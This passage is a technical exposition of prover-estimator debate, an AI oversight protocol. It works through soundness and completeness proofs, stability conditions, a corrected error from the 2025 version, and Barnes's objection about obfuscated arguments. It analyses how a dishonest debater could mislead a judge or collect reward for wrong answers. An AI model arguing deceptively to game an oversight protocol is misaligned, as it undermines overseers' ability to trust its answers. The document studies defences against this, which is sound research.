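For the ten ranges of the RSA-2048 debate, tests that count the false subclaims move Bob towards combinations in which exactly one is false. After that, no test that Alice can compute favours one range over another, so no correction does either. Bob ends with the estimates he gave in that debate, a chance of roughly 1/10 for each range.

The procedure has to stop because each correction brings the estimates closer to the truth by at least a fixed amount. To measure the distance, take the squared difference between $h(x,z)$ and $g(x,z)$, add these up over all combinations $z$, and average over $x$. Call this $D$. For the uniform estimates at the start, it is $1 - 1/2^q$, which is less than 1. The advantage of a test can also be written as

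$$\mathrm{Adv}_f = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_z f(x,z,h(x))\,\big(g(x,z) - h(x,z)\big),$$

so a test with a large advantage points, on average, from Bob's estimates towards the truth. Expanding the square after a correction of step size $s$ gives

$$D_{\text{new}} \le D_{\text{old}} - 2s\,|\mathrm{Adv}_f| + s^2\, 2^q.$$

The last term allows for overshooting, and it contains $2^q$ because the correction changes up to $2^q$ numbers by at most $s$ each. Returning to genuine probabilities in step 4 can't increase the distance, because the truth is also a set of genuine probabilities. With $s = \delta/2^q$ and an advantage of at least $\delta$, each correction lowers $D$ by at least $\delta^2/2^q$. Since $D$ starts below 1 and can't become negative, there are at most $2^q/\delta^2$ corrections.

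Dwork and colleagues use this kind of argument for their predictors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a step size that shrinks over time. They get the same order of magnitude, $O(2^q/\delta^2)$, from a general theorem about online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess as the loss function changes.

Bob needs at most $2^q/\delta^2$ corrections, however hard the right answers are to compute. Results of this type go back to a 2009 theorem by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, which Dwork and Tankala (2025) restate in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*. In their version, every function has a stand-in of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ whose random outputs no test of size $s$ can distinguish from the function's real outputs with an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

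The finished Bob is a circuit that contains the list of successful tests. Given a new claim, he starts from uniform estimates and applies the recorded corrections in order. Each one involves evaluating a test on all $2^q$ combinations, which makes about $2^{2q}/\delta^2$ evaluations in total. A test is itself a circuit of size about $nq$, for a question of $n$ bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then multiply by a further $2^q$ because Bob has to write out his entire distribution, and arrive at a size of $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n/\delta^2)$ per round. (The recorded corrections already seem to produce all $2^q$ probabilities at once, so this last factor may be avoidable.)

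A 2022 algorithm by Dwork and others needs computation that grows more slowly with the number of combinations, but also depends on the logarithm of the number of possible tests. For neural networks, that logarithm is about as large as the number of weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a procedure that avoids this dependence, but its computation grows faster with $2^q$.

Many of the tests contain calls to Alice, so Bob in effect asks a copy of her what she would do if he gave certain estimates. Even if Alice knows more than Bob, he can get from the copy whatever knowledge she uses against him. Suppose she can tell which range contains the factor, and always picks that range and says that Bob's probability is too high. Then a test that includes "the range Alice would pick" has a large advantage, and the procedure corrects Bob's estimate for that range.

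### How one round limits the next

To apply this to a whole debate, we fix Alice's strategy and build Bob's from the top down. We start with his opening estimate for questions drawn from the training distribution. We then build his estimates for round $d$, for the claims that arise when Alice plays her fixed strategy against that opening estimate, and continue down to round 1.

Alice collects the initial reward when the answer drawn from Bob's opening estimate matches hers, so her answer defines a test that the drawn answer passes or fails. If the draw always gave the right answer, her average initial reward would be $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the proportion of questions she answers correctly. Drawing from Bob's estimate instead changes this average by less than $\delta$. So Alice can't collect the initial reward much more often than she is right.

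In a later round $k$, the consistency reward is Alice's verdict $a_k$ times the gap between the newly drawn verdict on the claim and Bob's earlier probability $\hat p_k$, scaled by $1/\rho^k$. The proof bounds the average of this reward in two steps.

First, pretend that the drawn answers are the right ones. The agreed rule turns right answers to the subclaims into the right answer to the claim, which we can call $t_k$. (The rule has to do this for every decomposition that it accepts, including those that a dishonest Alice chooses.) Her average reward, leaving out the stakes, is then the average of $a_k(t_k - \hat p_k)$. But the current claim was one of the subclaims in the previous round, and $\hat p_k$ is the probability that Bob gave it there. Consider the test that multiplies Alice's verdict $a_k$ by the answer to the subclaim she picked. It averages $\mathbb{E}[a_k t_k]$ on the right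 answers and $\mathbb{E}[a_k \hat p_k]$ on draws from Bob's distribution. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_k(t_k - \hat p_k)\big] = \mathrm{Adv}_f < \delta,$$

where the advantage is measured against Bob's estimates from the round before. In the earlier example, Bob gave a probability of 0.7 to a group of claims of which 60% were true. If Alice steers every debate to one of these claims and says "too high", she earns an average of $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$, which is exactly the advantage of the test.

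Second, we put Bob's draws back in place of the right answers. A small circuit can compute Alice's reward in the round from the claim, the drawn answers and a call to Alice, so the reward belongs to the family of tests. Bob's estimates for this round are also indistinguishable from the truth, so the swap changes her average reward by less than another $\delta$. Her expected reward in the round is therefore below $2\delta$.

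In round 0 the judge rules on the claim, so there are no draws from Bob to put back, only the first step applies, and the bound is $\delta$. This step relies on the rule that a copy of Alice supplies the evidence, which forces her answers at the bottom to belong to a single consistent proof.

### The soundness theorem

Adding up the initial reward, the $d$ rounds with estimates and the judge's round gives

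$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}] < \frac{\mathbb{P}[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \underbrace{\delta + 2d\,\delta + \delta}_{(2d+2)\,\delta}.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write $(2d+1)\delta$, which appears to miss one $\delta$. This makes no difference to the result, since one can build Bob with a slightly smaller $\delta$. If $\eta$ is the total error that we are willing to accept, setting $\delta = \eta/(2d+2)$ yields their soundness theorem: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob of size $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$, able to call Alice at each gate, who holds her expected payoff to

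$$\frac{\mathbb{P}[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

In the drug example, with one level and $\rho = 1.5$, the first term is 0.444 if Alice always answers correctly, 0.356 if she is right on 80% of questions, and zero if she is always wrong, however she argues. The theorem doesn't require her decompositions to be stable, so the same limit applies when she argues from a fragile one. Here $\rho$ only determines how much is at stake.

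The value of $\eta$ has to be small compared with these payoffs. If it were 0.444, the bound for an Alice who is always wrong would be as high as the payoff of one who is always right. Answering an extra fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions wrongly lowers the first term by $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set $\eta$ to this amount when they turn the theorem into a statement about correct answers. In the drug example, if $\varepsilon = 0.05$, then $\eta$ is 0.022 and $\delta$ is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

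### An average, against one known prover

The bound holds on average over questions, so Bob may still be badly wrong about some of them. With $\delta = 1/180$, suppose that on one question in 400 Bob is certain of the wrong answer and Alice knows it. A test that returns 1 or $-1$ on those questions and 0 on all others has an advantage of at most $2/400 = 0.005$, which is below the threshold. The procedure would therefore never correct the error, and Alice could collect the full stakes whenever one of these questions came up. This may not matter much for training, because her average reward barely changes, but it matters more to anyone relying on a single debate to settle an important question. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that an average-case analysis was necessary, though they had no proof. In October, Li and colleagues published a different protocol for the same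 class of problems, with a guarantee that covers each question separately.

Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, which determines which subclaims come up in each round, how often, and which tests his estimates have to pass. If she starts to split claims in a new way, the debates reach claims on which nobody corrected Bob's estimates. The theorem then guarantees that a different Bob can handle the new Alice, but not that a single Bob can handle every Alice. An honest Alice, however, can use the same strategy against any opponent.

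Also, nobody can run the procedure that constructs Bob. Step 2 requires comparing his estimates with the right answers to the subclaims, and if those were available there would be no need for a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining them would take exponential computing power. Dwork and colleagues can correct their medical program because the hospital's records show who survived five years later. In a debate, however, the judge rules on one small claim at the bottom, and the right answers to the claims above it remain unknown.

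So the theorem proves that a good Bob exists and is not too large, but it gives no method for finding him. In practice, a developer would have to hope that ordinary training on the debate rewards leads to something like him. Bob loses reward for every error that Alice can exploit, but that incentive alone doesn't ensure that training succeeds, and some training runs have failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this among the open problems of its Alignment Project. It expects that the exponential-time construction is necessary in general and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version would work.

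### What the estimator costs

Even if training could find this Bob, he might be too expensive. Substituting $\eta = \varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ into the theorem gives a size of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2\,\rho^{2(d+1)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Checking the complete argument instead would mean checking the $q^d$ claims at its lowest level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that prover-estimator debate improves on this by a polynomial factor when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$. The formula gives a more precise condition. Each additional level multiplies Bob's size by about $\rho^2$ and the number of lowest-level claims by $q$, so the protocol can improve on a complete check only if $\rho < \sqrt{q}$.

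The table applies this to claims that hold if a majority of their subclaims do. For such a claim, $\rho$ is the number of true subclaims divided by how many of them would have to be false to overturn the majority. With 15 subclaims of which ten are true, three of those ten would have to be false, so $\rho$ is 10/3. The last column gives the number of levels at which $2^{3q}\rho^{2(d+1)}$ drops below $q^d$. These figures were calculated from the theorem's bound and do not appear in the paper. They leave out the factors $q$, $n$, $d^2$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, each of which would make Bob larger.

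| Subclaims ($q$) | True subclaims | $\rho$ | $\rho^2$ | $2^{3q}$ | Levels before Bob is smaller than the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 512 | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 512 | never |
| 15 | 15 | 1.88 | 3.5 | $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 23 |
| 15 | 10 | 3.33 | 11.1 | $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 112 |
| 15 | 9 | 4.5 | 20.3 | $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ | never |
| 99 | 66 | 3.88 | 15.1 | $2.5 \times 10^{89}$ | 111 |

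The case with ten true subclaims out of 15 meets the condition, since 3.33 is below $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$. But because of the factor of $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, Bob only becomes smaller than the full argument at 112 levels, when the argument has about $10^{132}$ claims at its lowest level, more than any debate will ever involve. If only nine of the 15 are true, adding levels makes Bob larger relative to the full argument. Wide decompositions make it easier to keep $\rho$ below $\sqrt q$, but they also make $2^{3q}$ extremely large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat $q$ as a constant, and their asymptotic statements leave out constant factors of any size.

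These numbers are upper limits on what Bob needs. They come from a procedure that starts with no knowledge and records every correction separately, and a trained network might represent the same estimates far more compactly. But in a realistic training run, the debaters would be copies of one model, or similar models, with roughly equal computing power. The theorem gives a reason to think the rules of the game are sound, but because it allows Bob to be trillions of times larger than Alice, it gives no numerical assurance about a particular pair of debaters.

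AISI asks whether one can remove any of the factors in Bob's size or show that the bound is tight. The factor $d^2$, which comes from the depth, looks removable. The proof allows for up to $2\delta$ in every round, but the reward in round $k$ has stakes of only $1/\rho^k$, so its share of the total is at most $2\delta/\rho^k$. For $\rho = 2$, these shares, together with the initial reward and the judge's round, add up to less than $3\delta$ no matter how many levels there are. Then $\delta$ can be $\eta/3$ instead of $\eta/(2d+2)$, which removes the $d^2$. This argument isn't in the paper either. It doesn't help with the factor $\rho^{2(d+1)}$, because the last rounds are played at nearly full stakes and $\delta$ has to be as small as before.

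That factor may be much harder to remove. Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, studied a closely related problem from cryptography, in which a circuit has to imitate $\ell$ hidden bits well enough to pass a family of tests to within $\varepsilon$. They found a circuit about $2^\ell/\varepsilon^2$ times as complex as the tests and proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no circuit can be smaller if it uses the tests only as black boxes and meets one further mild condition. Bob's $q$ subclaims correspond to the hidden bits. If the result carries over, two of the three factors of $2^q$ in his size could be removed, but one would have to stay, as would the $1/\delta^2$ that produces $\rho^{2(d+1)}$. The result may not carry over, though, because a single Alice may give rise to far fewer tests than the lower bound assumes.

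AISI also asks whether a protocol could work with less computing power for Bob, the estimator, than the present one needs. Until recently, the theory seemed to rule out a Bob smaller than the tests he has to pass. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) explains one of the standard arguments. For any fixed size of imitating circuit, there is a function slightly too complex for any circuit of that size to predict better than chance. A somewhat larger test can compute the function and expose every imitation.

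Dwork and Tankala get around this by fixing the function before choosing the size. For any function, there is some size $s$ at which a circuit can pass even tests of size $s^{100}$, which gain an advantage of at most 1/10. But $s$ depends on the function, and the theorem guarantees only that it lies between $n$ and a fixed power of $n$ whose exponent is around $10^{300}$. In a debate, Bob could then be much smaller than Alice, but only at sizes that depend on the correct answers to the questions, which nobody knows in advance.

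## Why an honest prover still comes out ahead, and when it does not

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to show that an honest Alice with a correct answer earns a decent payoff whatever Bob does. Soundness alone is not enough, because a game that never rewarded Alice would be sound, since she could gain nothing by lying, but would give her no reason to answer correctly. Guaranteeing her a decent payoff is difficult because the estimates that protect Bob from obfuscated arguments also work against true ones.

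Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 99 steps, all of them necessary. Bob gives the theorem a probability of 0. When Alice lists the steps, he says that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be it, so every step gets a probability of 98/99. These estimates are consistent with his first one, so Alice earns no consistency reward. She then picks a step and says that his estimate is too low. The judge finds the step valid, and she gains 1/99. Bob therefore loses only about 0.01 for giving a true theorem a probability of 0. If each step rests on 99 smaller ones, he loses about 0.0001.

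An honest Bob would give the same estimates if one of the steps were false and nobody could find it. The completeness proof has to exclude arguments like this one, so it places a condition on how Alice splits her claims.

### How far small doubts can move a conclusion

The condition is called stability. Let $M(z)$ be the verdict that the agreed rule gives when the answers to the subclaims are $z$, and let $z^*$ be the right answers. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if every joint distribution $D$ that Bob could give satisfies

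$$\Big|\,\mathbb{P}_{z\sim D}[M(z)=1]-M(z^*)\Big| \;\le\; \rho\cdot\max_i\Big|\,\mathbb{P}_{z\sim D}[z_i=1]-z^*_i\Big|.$$

The left side is the error that Bob's distribution implies for the claim, and the maximum on the right is his largest error on any single subclaim. In the drug example, Bob could keep his estimate for the drug at 0.4 and give each trial 0.6. His errors would then be 0.6 on the drug and 0.4 on each trial. Their ratio is 1.5, which is the value of $\rho$ in that example, so he could not make his largest error on a trial any smaller while keeping the same estimate for the drug.

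Checking this condition directly would mean going through infinitely many distributions. Li and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing all of their answers at once would change the verdict. Give each sensitive block $B$ a weight $w_B \ge 0$, with the restriction that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

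$$\mathrm{fbs} = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely (although the number of blocks can grow exponentially with $q$).

To see why it gives the smallest valid $\rho$, suppose first that Bob's largest error on any subclaim is $\varepsilon$. Whenever the drawn answers lead to a wrong verdict, the subclaims that came out wrong form a sensitive block. Let the weight of each such block be its probability under Bob's distribution divided by $\varepsilon$. These weights are valid because, for each subclaim $i$, the weights of the blocks containing $i$ sum to at most Bob's error on $i$ divided by $\varepsilon$, which is at most 1. The total weight is therefore at most fbs, so the probability of a wrong verdict is at most $\mathrm{fbs}\cdot\varepsilon$.

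Conversely, suppose the best possible weights sum to $R$. Bob can draw block $B$ with probability $w_B/R$ and reverse the right answers in it. The verdict is then always wrong, while his error on any one subclaim is at most $1/R$, so $\rho$ must be at least $R$.

$\rho$ is also at least 1 whenever some combination of answers would change the verdict, since a single sensitive block can always have a weight of 1. Bob can always claim a 10% chance that every subclaim in some sensitive block fails at once. He is then off by 10 percentage points on each of those subclaims and on the conclusion.

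### Three arguments with 99 subclaims

Every linear program has a second form, its dual, with the same solution. Here the dual gives a weight $t_i \ge 0$ to each subclaim instead of each block, requires every sensitive block to contain a total weight of at least 1, and asks for the smallest sum of all the weights. If a set of block weights and a set of subclaim weights have the same total, both must be optimal. (In the October 2026 protocol, the subclaim weights determine how often Bob samples each subclaim.)

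In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim about statistical methods holds if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and 66 of them do. A majority is at least 50, so the claim is overturned only if at least 17 of the 66 fail. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the dual, because every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading the same total evenly over all groups of 17 satisfies the original program, because each paper belongs to 17/66 of the groups. So $\rho$ is 66/17. They give it as 4, the limit for a large number of papers.

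If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one failure among those 50 changes the answer. Each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so $\rho$ is 50. If the claim requires all 99 subclaims to be true, as in the proof with 99 steps, $\rho$ is 99 for the same reason.

| Agreed rule | True subclaims | Failures that overturn it | $\rho$ | Doubt per true subclaim if Bob denies the claim outright |
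|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All must be true | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The first two rows use the same rule, so stability depends on the actual answers as well as the rule. Query complexity researchers usually take the maximum value over all possible answers, which is 50 for a majority of 99. An honest Alice only needs the value to be low for the correct answers to her own subclaims.

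Some rules are stable however many subclaims there are. A paper on quantum proof systems, *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026), uses a version of the sensitivity measure for rules that return any number from 0 to 1. Each block counts in proportion to how far it moves the result. The paper cites a theorem that this sensitivity is at most $\frac{\pi^2}{4}$ times the square of the rule's degree as a polynomial. A rule that returns the share of subclaims that hold has degree 1, and its sensitivity is exactly 1. For a rule of degree 2, the bound is about 9.9 for any number of subclaims.

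### The completeness proof

In the proof, an honest Alice gives the right answer, splits every claim stably, truthfully says whether Bob's estimates are too low or too high, and always continues with the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. Let $t_k$ be the right answer to the claim in round $k$, and let $e_k = |t_k - \hat p_k|$ be Bob's error on it.

If his new estimates were exactly right, they would imply $t_k$, and Alice would gain $e_k$ times the stakes. But they may be wrong too. Because Alice picks the worst-estimated subclaim, Bob's largest error in the new distribution is $e_{k-1}$, the error that he carries into the next round. By stability, his new estimates imply a probability for the current claim that is within $\rho\,e_{k-1}$ of the truth. Her expected reward is therefore

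$$\mathbb{E}[r_k] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho^k}\big(e_k - \rho\, e_{k-1}\big) \;=\; \frac{e_k}{\rho^k} - \frac{e_{k-1}}{\rho^{k-1}}.$$

This can be negative. If Bob opened with a small error and now makes a larger one, Alice may lose in this round, but he then has more to lose later. When we add up rounds $d$ to 1, each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

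$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\frac{e_k}{\rho^k} - \frac{e_{k-1}}{\rho^{k-1}}\right) = \frac{e_d}{\rho^d} - e_0.$$

The last term comes from round 1, where the power of $\rho$ is $\rho^0 = 1$. In round 0 the judge rules correctly and Alice gains exactly $e_0$, which cancels it. Her initial reward averages $(1-e_d)/\rho^{d+1}$, because Bob gave her answer a probability of $1-e_d$. Altogether,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}] \;\ge\; \frac{1-e_d}{\rho^{d+1}} + \frac{e_d}{\rho^d} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

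The last step uses only $\rho \ge 1$. Bob gains $e_d/\rho^{d+1}$ from an opening error of $e_d$ and loses at least $\rho$ times as much. The bound holds for every question that satisfies the assumptions and against every Bob, even one with unlimited computing power, as long as the random draws are fair.

For example, with $\rho = 4$ and two levels, the guaranteed payoff is $1/4^3 = 1/64$, or about 0.0156. This value of $\rho$ fits a majority vote over 13 subclaims of which eight are true, since two of the eight would have to fail to change the result. Suppose the right answer is yes and Bob says 0.2, an error of 0.8. This cuts Alice's initial reward by $0.8/64 = 0.0125$. He then has three options. He can give accurate estimates for the subclaims and lose immediately on the inconsistency. He can stay consistent by claiming an 80% chance that some pair of the eight fails, which puts an error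 of 0.2 on each, and then give accurate estimates one level down. Or he can do the same at the second level, shrink the error to 0.05, and take the loss when the judge rules.

| Bob's errors $e_2, e_1, e_0$ | Loss in round 2 | Loss in round 1 | Loss on the ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8/16 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0 | 0.2/4 = 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

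He loses 0.05 in each case, four times what he gained. In each round he can divide his error by at most $\rho$, and the stakes grow by the same factor.

Alice loses this guarantee if she argues from a fragile decomposition under the same stakes. With majorities of 50 out of 99 at both levels, Bob can deny her answer completely and divide his error by 50 at each level, from 1 to 0.02 to 0.0004. Alice receives 0.0004 for a correct answer instead of 0.0156. Setting $\rho$ to 50 from the start would restore her guarantee, but the guaranteed payoff would be only $1/50^3$, or 0.000008.

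### The error in the 2025 version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally defined stability using the conditional probabilities that Bob gave for each subclaim in turn under the 2025 rules. They called a decomposition stable if the conclusion was off by less than $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever all of these probabilities were within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The main theorem used $\rho = 1/2$, so errors had to shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion.

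That theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later designed the October 2026 protocol with Brown-Cohen, found the error, and the July 2026 version contains their correction.

The difference between the definitions shows up when Bob claims that failures are correlated. Suppose a claim holds if most of nine studies are sound, and all nine are. If Bob gives each study a 0.9 chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that five or more fail is about 0.0009, so his estimate for the claim is almost unaffected. If he instead says there is a 10% chance that all nine fail together, each study still has a 0.9 chance, but his estimate for the claim is off by 0.1. The old definition counted this as a large error, because Bob gives the second study no chance of being sound once the first has failed. But Alice saw only the conditional probabilities for the answers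 drawn. Nine times out of ten, all the studies came out sound, and the worst estimate she saw was the 0.9 for the first.

The 2025 proof had a gap here. It bounded Bob's errors only along the sequence of answers that was drawn, but then applied a definition that requires the bound for every possible sequence. The corrected definition depends only on Bob's probability for each subclaim taken alone, which Alice can compute from the joint distribution.

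The correction also affects where stable arguments might come from. In their June 2025 overview, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that stable versions of an argument exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each judgment at the bottom of the argument. The method takes a majority vote over the evidence, much as John von Neumann used majority votes in the 1950s to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Under the corrected definition, this no longer makes an argument stable if all its steps are necessary. Ten necessary steps have a $\rho$ of 10. If nine pieces of evidence support each step, five have to fail for the step to fail, so the linear program gives $10 \times \frac{9}{5} = 18$. The extra evidence makes $\rho$ worse because Bob can claim that the pieces of evidence for some step fail together.

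A protocol could forbid him to say so if everyone agreed that the evidence was independent. But Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge, given three pieces of evidence for a claim, could tell whether the pieces are independent. They also leave open whether stable arguments exist under weaker assumptions and how often people can find independent evidence in practice.

### Knowing the answer is not enough

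The completeness proof also assumes provability, meaning that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim her decomposition raises, at every level, and can supply the evidence at the bottom. If stability and provability each hold on 99% of questions, both hold on at least 98%, and the guarantee applies to those.

An argument can be perfectly stable without being provable. Alice can establish with a primality test that RSA-2048 is composite. Suppose she argues for this by splitting the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claiming that at least one range contains a factor. Exactly one does. Every sensitive block includes that range, so $\rho$ is 1, the best possible value. But if Bob gives every range a probability of 0, Alice knows that one of the ten zeros is completely wrong but not which one. She has to guess, and then guess again at every level below. She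 is now in the position Bob was in under the old rules, and he can deny a true answer with almost no penalty.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview, a reader asked about questions without stable arguments, and Irving explained why the theory needs provability. Otherwise, one could always get plenty of independent evidence by replacing a problem with its multilinear extension over a finite field, a standard technique that rewrites a calculation on bits as a polynomial over a much larger set of numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so even one wrong bit in the original would show up at nearly any point that someone checked. Such an argument would be very robust, but computing the polynomial's value at a typical point can require the whole original calculation. Alice could understand each step of her own argument and still generally be unable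 to answer questions about this encoded version.

So Alice has to find a decomposition that is robust and also follows what she knows. For the composite number, she could instead split the argument into claims about why the primality test works and what result it gave. She can answer those, but they form a mathematical proof, and proofs are seldom robust.

### Correct arguments that the protocol turns away

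A long proof in which every step matters has $\rho = q$. With 99 steps at each of two levels, the guaranteed payoff is $1/99^3$, about one in a million. The theorem formally covers such a proof, but the protocol takes no less work than checking every step. If the designers have chosen a smaller $\rho$, an honest Alice with this proof has no guaranteed payoff.

The protocol remains sound without stability, because the limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff doesn't depend on it. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If a developer overestimates how stable a field's arguments are, the protocol fails to reward some correct answers, but it doesn't start rewarding wrong ones. That is the safer failure, though it still hinders training. On a question where every correct argument is unstable, Alice may earn hardly more for the truth than for a falsehood,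 so she has little reason to learn the right answer.

Li and colleagues defend the restriction as natural when people must make uncertain judgments at every step. If only 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, one misjudged paper would reverse it, so a careful reader shouldn't put much trust in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the overall result changes.

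This defence is convincing for evidence of that kind but doesn't extend to mathematics. A thousand-step proof is just as fragile by this measure, but mathematicians rightly trust it when each step is certain. For such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose sending the delicate steps to a formal proof checker, a program that verifies every inference. The debate could then treat a whole lemma as one settled claim. This works only where someone can write the reasoning in a formal language. A legal case that depends on 20 separate conditions also fails if any one of them fails, but a proof checker can't verify conditions such as the credibility of a witness.

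### Barnes's objection

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview, Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading.

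She thinks the problem has always been completeness. It is easy to get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but hard to do so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples from the original post. If a doubt of 1% or 2% about each claim can change the conclusion, as it often could in the physics debates, $\rho$ is high, and the completeness theorem guarantees the honest side very little.

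Irving agreed with Barnes. He said the overview team hoped to see more experiments with human participants and more datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments, since most experiments after the original work had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes why she held her view. He suggested that most people who knew of obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that these threaten only completeness, so the result should be significant news to them. The two positions are compatible. The theorem moved the difficulty from catching lies to finding robust honest arguments, which is real progress for anyone who had thought that obfuscation made lies impossible to penalise, but Barnes had been worried about the honest arguments all along.

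She thought the problem might still be manageable, because obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. They might be hard to construct for most claims, or a debater who knows something might usually be able to find a compact and stable argument for it. She allowed that the honest debaters in her trials may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned one of Christiano's, a model that learns to translate without any example translations. Such a model might know what a sentence means without having a short argument for it.

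The other way would be a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians can often quickly recognise a false lemma in a proof about primality testing because they understand the concepts, but nobody has a comparable sense of which range contains a factor. A protocol that used this difference could accept long, fragile arguments if the debaters understood them well. Prover-estimator debate does not make this distinction, and gives both arguments the same $\rho$ if both need every step.

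Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether the book uses one particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic doesn't show which proof is in the book, and the honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or standard. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in this test.

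## From expected payoffs to correct answers

The soundness and completeness theorems are about what Alice can earn, but a developer wants correct answers. Together, the theorems imply that if Alice is often wrong, she would earn more against a good Bob by becoming honest, so the two players are not in equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, the fraction of her answers that are wrong is less than $5\varepsilon$, where the developer chooses the accuracy $\varepsilon$.

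### Where the 5ε comes from

Let $R = 1/\rho^{d+1}$ be the payoff for a correct answer against an accurate Bob, and let $V(A,B)$ be Alice's average payoff when she plays strategy $A$ and Bob plays $B$. In an approximate equilibrium, each player may fall short of their best payoff by up to $\alpha$. The theorem assumes that $\alpha < \varepsilon R$, that the soundness error $\eta$ is $\varepsilon R$, and that stability and provability each fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon R$ of the questions.

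Take any such equilibrium $(A,B)$ in which a share $\gamma$ of the answers are wrong.

1. By the soundness theorem, there is a Bob, $B'$, who holds this Alice to $V(A,B') \le (1-\gamma)R + \varepsilon R$.
2. Bob's actual strategy is within $\alpha$ of his best reply, so $V(A,B) \le (1-\gamma)R + \varepsilon R + \alpha$.
3. By the completeness theorem, an honest strategy $A'$ earns at least $R - 2\varepsilon R$ against any Bob. The $2\varepsilon R$ allows for the questions on which stability or provability fails.
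4. Alice's actual strategy is within $\alpha$ of the best one she could commit to, so $V(A,B) \ge R - 2\varepsilon R - \alpha$.

The second and fourth lines limit the same payoff from above and below. Together they give

$$R - 2\varepsilon R - \alpha \;\le\; (1-\gamma)R + \varepsilon R + \alpha,$$

$$\gamma R \;\le\; 3\varepsilon R + 2\alpha,$$

$$\gamma \;\le\; 3\varepsilon + \frac{2\alpha}{R} \;<\; 5\varepsilon.$$

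With $\rho = 4$, two levels and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $R$ is 1/64, or 0.0156. Alice would earn at least 0.0150 by answering honestly, so in equilibrium she earns at least about 0.0147. If 10% of her answers are wrong, Bob can limit her payoff to 0.0144, or 0.0147 once we allow for his own shortfall. At any higher error rate, this upper limit would fall below the lower one, so in equilibrium at most about 10% of her answers are wrong.

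The constant 5 is slightly too small. The third line bounds Alice's loss on each exceptional question by 1, but the three rounds in this example have stakes of 1/16, 1/4 and 1, so she could lose up to 1.31 on a single question. Counting that loss in full gives about $5.7\varepsilon$.

The assumption about exceptional questions matters more. Here $\varepsilon R$ is about 0.0003, so stability and provability may each fail on only one question in 3,200. If each failed on one in 100, Alice could lose an average of 0.026 from those questions while earning only 0.015 from all the others, and the proof would give no limit on her errors. The requirement is this strict because Alice earns far less from a correct answer than she can lose in one bad debate. She could avoid losing anything on exceptional questions by saying "about right" in every round. Stability and provability could then each fail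 on one question in 50, and the bound would still be $5\varepsilon$. This variant isn't in the paper, and it depends on Alice recognising those questions.

### Why the prover has to lead
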